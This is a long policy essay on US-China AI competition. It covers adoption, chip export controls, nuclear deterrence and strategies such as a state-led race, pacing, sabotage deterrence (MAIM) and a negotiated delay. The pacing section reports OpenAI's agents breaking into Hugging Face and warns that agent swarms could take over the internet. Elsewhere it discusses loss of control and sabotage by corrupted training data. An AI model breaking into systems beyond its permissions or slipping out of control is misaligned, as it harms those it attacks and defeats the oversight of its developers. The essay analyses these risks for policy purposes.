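Whether the United States or China leads in AI adoption depends largely on the measure. In the first survey, American firms were slightly ahead in fully implementing AI, although more Chinese firms had started to use it. Microsoft's figures show a higher percentage of people using AI in the United States, but they imply about 150 million users in China and 58 million in the United States. China had more than five times as many factory robots as the United States in 2024, while American firms make more use of cloud computing, which makes new software easier to roll out.

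Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that China may already be years ahead in putting AI to work in ports, power grids and hospitals. Surveys conflict too much to support so large a lead across the whole economy, though China is clearly strong in robotics. CSIS reports that Airbnb runs its customer service on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. This fits Ding's theory well, because an American business is gaining from a Chinese invention, much as American manufacturers once gained from European science.

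Growth figures show the building of data centres more clearly than the use of AI. According to CSIS, US GDP grew by only 0.1% in the first half of 2025 when information-processing equipment and software, a category that includes data centres, is excluded. That figure reflects spending on infrastructure, so it cannot show whether firms that use AI have become more productive.

Economists' forecasts of productivity gains from AI over the coming decade differ about tenfold, even when they use the same method. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks that AI could profitably take over within ten years, about 4.6%, by an average cost saving of about 14.4%, and got a productivity gain of roughly 0.66% over the whole decade. In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used other published estimates in the same calculation and got a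 median gain of 0.68 percentage points per year. Both papers are about AI that makes some existing tasks cheaper, so neither is much of a guide to AGI.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, expected far larger effects than either paper, but did not expect them to come mainly from automated research. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they argued that research accounts for a modest part of economic growth, and that research requires so many different abilities that an AI able to fully replace a researcher could also do many other jobs. Most of the value would then come from AI doing ordinary work throughout the economy. Someone who accepts this argument can expect extraordinary growth and still advise a government to focus on adoption, because the gains would go to the country that used the most AI.

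### When a lead feeds on itself

Widespread adoption might also make a lead permanent. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, modelled a leading and a following economy that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they deploy it and how much hardware they own. Better AI encourages deployment, deployment generates experience that improves the AI, and the proceeds pay for more data centres. Imitation works in the other direction. Reduced to its simplest form, the contest is

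growth rate of the lead = f − d

where f is the rate at which feedback widens the lead and d is the rate at which imitation erodes it. If f is 20% a year and d is 30%, the lead shrinks by 10% a year. Swap the two numbers and it doubles in about seven years.

Across thousands of simulations with very different assumptions, Sytsma found two robust patterns: either the follower caught up, or a modest early lead grew into extreme dominance. Either an intelligence explosion or deployment with heavy reinvestment was enough to produce dominance, so premise 3 could be true even if premise 1 were false. The follower could delay or avoid dominance that came from deployment, especially by acting early, but it could do little about an explosion already under way.

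The model assumes that AGI can perfectly replace human labour and that firms can deploy it reliably, which comes close to assuming premise 2. It is best read as describing what would happen if Ding's obstacles disappeared. It still challenges the view that slow adoption makes a lead harmless, because a gap that widens by 10% a year is easy to ignore for the first few years.

### Defeating a nuclear-armed rival

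A country that falls behind economically can still refuse to obey, especially if it has nuclear weapons. To impose its will by force, the leading country would have to prevent retaliation. AI might help it find the rival's submarines and mobile launchers by combining satellite images, sonar and intercepted messages. AI might also help it hack the rival's chain of command so that the order to retaliate never arrived, or guide missile defences good enough to stop any missiles that survived a first strike.

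Any attempt to use AI to escape nuclear retaliation would have to work almost perfectly. Suppose that a rival has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the failures are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one launcher survives. At 99.9% the chance is still about 10%, and a single surviving launcher could destroy a city. The attacker could never rehearse the whole operation, and the rival could respond by adding warheads, hiding them better or ordering its forces to launch at the first warning. Such an order would make an accidental war more likely, so seeking an advantage could leave both countries less safe. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), likewise doubt that AI will soon undo nuclear deterrence.

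Superintelligence might find methods nobody has thought of, but new sensors, interceptors or weapons would need factories and tests, which take time and which a rival might notice. Hacking would be the fastest way to exploit a lead in software, but the attacker would have to trust that no isolated radio link or sealed written order remained. That would be a big risk to take based on intelligence about an enemy's most secret systems.

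*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) argues that superpowers without an effective agreement would probably race for AI that offered an overwhelming strategic advantage, and that the winner could gain unchallengeable dominance if such systems are feasible. In *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, August 2026), Jacob Stokes asks more broadly how AGI might cause Washington or Beijing to gain or lose power and influence. Reaching AGI first would not necessarily bring military dominance, because an army would still have to turn the model into working equipment and trained units. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre treat the integration of AI into national security organisations as a race separate from the race to innovate.

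Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to make differences in manufacturing, energy and alliances irrelevant. The case for racing to a decisive advantage requires AI that can overcome a nuclear deterrent and still obeys one government, and evidence that AI could overcome the deterrent doesn't show that it would obey.

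### How long rivals need to catch up

*AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026), a commentator's newsletter, put the American lead over China at nine months in November 2026, up from three to six. This is a rough estimate, and a comparison of public models leaves out any that companies keep for their own use. China's leading developers often release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so once one of them has a capability, it soon spreads far beyond China.

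If a decade of progress fits into a year, as Aschenbrenner projected, a nine-month lead amounts to seven and a half years of progress at the earlier pace. The follower might begin the same acceleration nine months later and stay only nine months behind, but the leader would have had those nine months to use systems the follower could not match. If the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled, as the evidence suggests, a nine-month lead is worth about eighteen months of progress at the earlier pace, which is valuable but hardly decisive.

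Rivals can catch up faster by imitating the leader's models. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. Elbaum (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that an adversary can do this without breaking into the Pentagon, because the military relies on commercial models that are available to the public. Companies can detect and block some of these campaigns. They can also keep their best model for internal use, but they would then lose much of the income and adoption that turn a lead into economic strength.

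Secrecy does not protect a lead if a rival steals the model itself. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies do not slow down. He argued that they should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and methods. Otherwise, he said, China could steal the superintelligence during an intelligence explosion. With a rival close behind, the Americans would then have a lot to lose by slowing down, even if their own systems were going wrong.

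A country that stole a model would still need chips to improve it. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images and public records to estimate that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a common unit, and projects 141,000 by early 2028. If automated researchers and their experiments both run on those chips, and λ is 0.6, a country with 7% of the leader's compute would improve a stolen model about a fifth as fast as the leader could, so theft would close the gap only briefly.

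The national totals are less lopsided than the comparison of single sites. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that the United States had about 75% of the world's capacity in clusters of AI chips in May 2025 and China had 15%, a ratio of five to one. China also rents compute abroad. ServerNews (2026), a Russian trade site citing the *South China Morning Post*, put this rented compute at the equivalent of a million H100s for 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That is more than ten times Horinger's present capacity, but Washington can restrict it. Parekh describes simultaneous American moves in November 2026 against rented chips, smuggled chips and distillation.

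Making the chips at home will take longer. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia produces roughly 25 times as much total compute as Huawei, and considers Huawei unlikely to catch up by 2030. Huawei's main shortage now is of fast memory. China should produce much more of it by 2028, but Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will by then get nine times as much compute as Huawei from each gigabyte, up from nearly three times. The compute deficit does not prevent China from training strong models. The Chinese company Meituan claims to have trained one with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. The deficit does more to limit how many such models China can train and how many copies it can run.

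### Chip controls without an explosion

If AI programs are about to take over AI research, every chip kept from a rival reduces the research it can do, which makes a simple case for strict American export controls. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes a case for controls that doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. Exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Chinese companies could then build some of the world's largest data centres and compete with American ones abroad. Sytsma's reinvestment loop offers a further reason for controls, since hardware is part of what lets a leader extend its lead through deployment alone.

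Ding's theory makes the controls look less valuable. Adoption needs chips too, so a shortage slows it, but it also depends on training engineers and reorganising firms. The controls also do more harm the longer they last, because they give Chinese buyers a reason to support Huawei. Ding adds that even the most advanced economies get most of their productivity gains from ideas that began abroad, which is a reason to keep any restrictions narrow. If AI takes forty years to change the balance of power, a chip shortage that ends in the 2030s may matter little.

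Without premise 1, the controls still make some sense, but they are no longer worth almost any sacrifice. The time horizon also affects what a government should restrict. President Trump has allowed sales of H200 chips to China, a decision that two researchers criticised in work collected in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026). In the same collection, Janet Egan and Michelle Nie argue for also restricting the machines that make chips. A ban on chips limits what China can buy today, while a ban on the machines limits what it can produce for years. A government that expects an explosion by 2028 should therefore care most about the chips, while one that expects a long contest over adoption has more reason to care about the machines.

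## Which strategy to choose when nobody knows which view is right

Aschenbrenner concludes from his forecast of automated AI research that the United States must build superintelligence before China does. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* starts from a similar forecast but concludes that the two countries should agree to wait until 2040. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, recommends that each side threaten to sabotage the other's attempt. A government that expects an intelligence explosion therefore still has to choose among strategies, and its choice depends on whether it fears a hostile state more than an AI system that nobody controls, and on whether it thinks a rival would keep an agreement.

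### A race led by the state

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would work under its direction, their main researchers would move into secure buildings, and allied democracies would join. He argued that a start-up can't keep Chinese spies out and shouldn't command such a powerful weapon. He also thought a large lead would make development safer, because a country two years ahead could spend months making its systems reliable, while one only two months ahead would feel it had to press on. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a similar programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

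In 1944 neither Germany nor Japan could have bombed Los Alamos. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that China could watch a giant computing site in the desert by satellite and strike it before it was finished. Many of the best AI researchers are Chinese nationals, so a US project would have to trust them or do without them.

A race may also change how much danger officials will accept. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would tolerate a more than 10% chance of losing control if the alternative were defeat. The lead Aschenbrenner argues for would improve safety only if the leader used it to slow down, and someone can always argue that the rival is closer than it looks.

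### Staying ahead while slowing down

Anthropic's chief executive would use the lead this way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet. He saw little point in a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about misaligned agents, but he now thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

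Amodei proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access much like an employee's, which Anthropic has already begun to allow. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, but proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

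Under Amodei's plan, Bauschard explains, democracies could slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. If that lead is about nine months, as Parekh estimated, it is too short to provide the year or two that Amodei wants. The rest would have to come from an agreement with China or from export controls that widen the gap. But Bauschard warns that a very large American lead might tempt Beijing to move against Taiwan or the American laboratories before it loses the chance.

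Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. Having evaluators inside the company only partly answers this objection, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found informative. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei believes, a club of democracies can't govern them. The paper proposes giving the United Nations a role in verification, and giving the countries most exposed to biological attacks and hacking a central role in setting the standards.

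OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. In September 2026, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for global standards under American leadership, while listing an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. In November, its *People must remain in control of the future* called for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would evolve, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair to the evolving limits, since a limit that keeps moving may never stop anyone. The safeguard requirement could stop a company if someone outside the company judged its safeguards.

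### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that sees a rival nearing superintelligence has reason to fear that the rival will control the system and dominate everyone, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. The state would want to sabotage the project in either case, and a rival that knows this has less reason to start such a project.

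The attacks escalate in steps. A state begins by spying on a laboratory's messages and staff. It may then sabotage the work covertly, for example by having an insider corrupt the training data so that the finished model performs poorly and nobody knows why. The precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. The next steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary. They want states to make the steps clear in advance, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake.

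Critics doubt that a state could learn enough about a rival's AI progress to know when to act. Satellites can spot a data centre but not a better algorithm. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND warned that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. The proposed red line is fully autonomous AI research, but AI's share of research work rises gradually, as it has at Anthropic. A foreign spy would struggle to tell whether AI was doing 90% or 100% of the work. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that the last stage might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond.

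Rehman and colleagues also questioned whether the threat would deter anyone. A state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well try.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Most projections have the final stage taking months or years. Vague red lines can deter, as they do for cyberattacks on the American power grid, because no rival has wanted to find out what would provoke a nuclear response. Even a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection, and refusing inspections would reveal its intentions. They expect the threat of sabotage to deter states for some years, until states can build a system of verification.

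Hendrycks and Khoja successfully rebut the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but they do less to show that states could manage sabotage safely. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. MAIM also requires laboratories to remain vulnerable. If China can sabotage a laboratory, it can probably steal from it too, and theft is the outcome Aschenbrenner and Christiano most want to prevent.

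Delaney tries to quantify the theory in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it would then delay the American project by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that all three happen. The three aren't independent, because China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation, and Delaney partly acknowledges this. But if he is roughly right, a government can't assume either that sabotage would prevent a race or that its own project would escape sabotage if it raced.

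### A negotiated delay

MIRI has drafted an international agreement that would ban the largest training runs, require monitoring of AI chips and restrict research that makes AI more efficient. *A Narrow Path* (2024), from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a 20-year ban on superintelligence while countries build institutions that could manage it. Hendrycks and colleagues object that armies want the capabilities that would trigger a halt, and that each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

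The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, is the most detailed attempt to answer that objection. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, a year before AI research would otherwise have become fully automated. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the text, explains how the deal could work without trust. Only a few companies can design or make advanced chips, and all of them answer to one side or the other. Both governments send inspectors to the factories, trace existing chips through sales records, and move them to licensed data centres that the other side can audit. They jointly raise a cap on AI capability, stop in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the best human experts, and use AI systems at that level to work on alignment.

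The authors estimate that inspectors would find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is plausible, because if λ is 0.6, as in the earlier example of a stolen model, a project with 1.5% of a country's chips advances about a twelfth as fast as one with all of them. But Plan A also makes all AI research public, so a secret project could copy the progress made elsewhere. Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions, has raised another problem. The licensed data centres would fill with chips that the deal keeps out of AI research, and if the deal collapsed, governments could switch all of them to research at once.

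A delay can also last too long. Astral Codex Ten notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years and that the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms keep improving, and once a university's computers can train a dangerous system, inspectors cannot find every project. Under Plan A, the delay therefore lasts about ten years and is used to solve particular problems.

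Governments would need public support for this. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, published a poll in which 64% of American adults said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is demonstrably safe, or ever. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. Such a general question doesn't measure how many people would accept slower growth, or a delay they suspected China wasn't observing. But the results suggest that a race would also have weak public support. Delaney likewise doubts that the American public cares much about a decisive advantage, and expects it to care a great deal about avoiding nuclear war.

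Public anger could also lead the government to take over the AI companies. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader asked why a government that feared superintelligence would leave it in private hands. A president might find seizing the companies easier than negotiating with Beijing, and would then control something close to Aschenbrenner's project.

### The case for resilience

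Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic measures would make matters worse if AI is a normal technology. Restricting powerful models to a few companies gives those companies more power over everyone else and leaves hospitals and utilities dependent on the same systems, so that a single flaw can affect them all. It also stops independent researchers from finding flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather spend on defences that work regardless of who has a dangerous tool, such as faster repair of software and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They also want governments to protect employees who report problems and to collect evidence about how people use AI.

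This approach suits harms that a society can survive and learn from. If nobody can regain control of a system, recovery may be impossible. A resilience policy also depends on peace between the great powers. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that people will keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI only if rival states are stable enough to let them build the necessary institutions. A government that spreads AI sensibly at home would still need a policy toward a rival that was racing.

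Resilience can also help a country compete. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that it should be a core part of a competitive national strategy. A country whose banks and power grid can withstand an AI failure can adopt AI faster, because each mistake does less damage.

### What a small probability can justify

Suppose that a preparation costs 1 unit whatever happens and averts a loss of 20 units if there is an intelligence explosion. If the probability of an explosion is p, the expected benefit is 20p, so the preparation is worthwhile whenever p is above 5%, even if the government thinks an explosion is unlikely. Given the evidence that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, a probability below 5% would be hard to defend.

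Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations like this because they think nobody has a sound basis for choosing p. That is a good reason to distrust any exact figure. The method is also easy to abuse, since an official can justify a policy at a probability of one in 2,000 by claiming that it averts a loss of 2,000 instead of 20. But for cheap preparations, a government only has to judge whether p is above a low threshold.

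The calculation fails for a race, because a race can itself cause a catastrophe. Let q be the chance that racing adds of a war or a loss of control, and let either cost 100 units. Racing pays only if

20p > 1 + 100q

If racing adds three percentage points of risk, the threshold for p rises from 5% to 20%. If it adds ten points, the threshold is 55%, and above 19 points racing isn't worthwhile even if an explosion is certain. The added risk also depends on the rival, which may respond by racing harder or by attacking. War could break out even if an explosion was never possible, because the rival would be acting on its fears. Anyone who uses a small probability of an explosion to argue for a secret national project has to show that q is even smaller.

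Cibralic (2026), in *The Strategist's Dilemma*, objects to trading off these losses at all. On her view, leaders owe their own citizens special protection, but they also have a duty not to expose people anywhere to catastrophic and irreversible harm. That duty rules out some strategies, and leaders may weigh national advantage only among those that remain. This approach excludes a reckless race more firmly than weighing the losses can. It helps less if a rival is already racing, because holding back may then also risk catastrophe.

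### Hedging between the two views

A government can also look for policies that do reasonably well in many possible futures. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman take this approach in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They ask whether AI is heading for superintelligence or will level off, whether breakthroughs are hard or easy to copy, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. The answers combine into eight possible worlds. Aschenbrenner's project makes the most sense in the one where superintelligence is near, copying is hard and China is racing. If copying is easy, China would soon have the project's model too.

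CFG's *The future of AI* describes five scenarios, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, that officials can use to test a policy. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) compare six model strategies and look for "no-regret" steps that a government could take before choosing among them.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a hedge for the military contest. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disable and prepare defences against whatever AI-enabled weapons a rival produced, without trying to win the race or restrict its pace. During the Cold War, missile submarines that could survive a first strike gave each side less reason to shoot first. Similarly, a country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason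 to attack to prevent it. The strategy would fail if superintelligence could overcome every defence, but the difficulty of defeating a nuclear deterrent makes that less likely in the first months. The strategy also conflicts with MAIM, which relies on AI projects staying easy to disable.

Sorting individual policies is more useful than choosing one camp's whole programme.

| Policy | If there is an explosion | If AI spreads like electricity |
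|---|---|---|
| Reports on how much research AI does | Early warning | Better statistics at a small cost |
| Stronger cyber and biological defences | Limit the damage | Worth having anyway |
| Research on verifying agreements | Makes a deal possible | Small waste |
| Training engineers and reorganising public services | Little help in the critical months | The main source of gains |
| Legal power to pause training runs | Could prevent a catastrophe | Mostly unused, but open to abuse |
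| A 20-year ban on superintelligence | Buys time if rivals comply | Intrusive controls for little benefit |
| One secret national project | Might win, or start a war | Takes chips and talent from the rest of the economy |
| Waiting for proof | Probably too late | Costs little |

The first three are useful under both views, or have little downside where they aren't useful. Training engineers and creating a power to pause each help mainly under one view, and the last three do serious harm if the government guesses wrong. To reduce the risk that the pause power is abused, a government can require a published trigger, a court's approval and an expiry date.

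The right level of laboratory security is harder to decide. Security protects trade secrets if AI is a normal technology and a lead if there is an explosion, but supporters of MAIM have a reason to oppose the strongest security. Delaney notes that they might prefer to leave laboratories open to foreign hackers, so that a worried rival doesn't have to use missiles. That risks a lot on a theory to which he gives a 25% chance. Moderate security that keeps out criminals and makes theft difficult is easier to justify.

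It also matters whether a government can reverse a policy. A reader of *AI 2040* argued on the Alignment Forum that deep uncertainty favours plans that people can amend later, and gave this as a reason against making all AI research public. A government can lift an export control or let its power to pause AI development lapse, but it can't make published research secret again.

Some options also disappear unless someone funds them early. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the equipment for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to develop. If AI research became fully automated in 2028, a government that began work on verification only then would not have the equipment ready when a rival wanted a deal.
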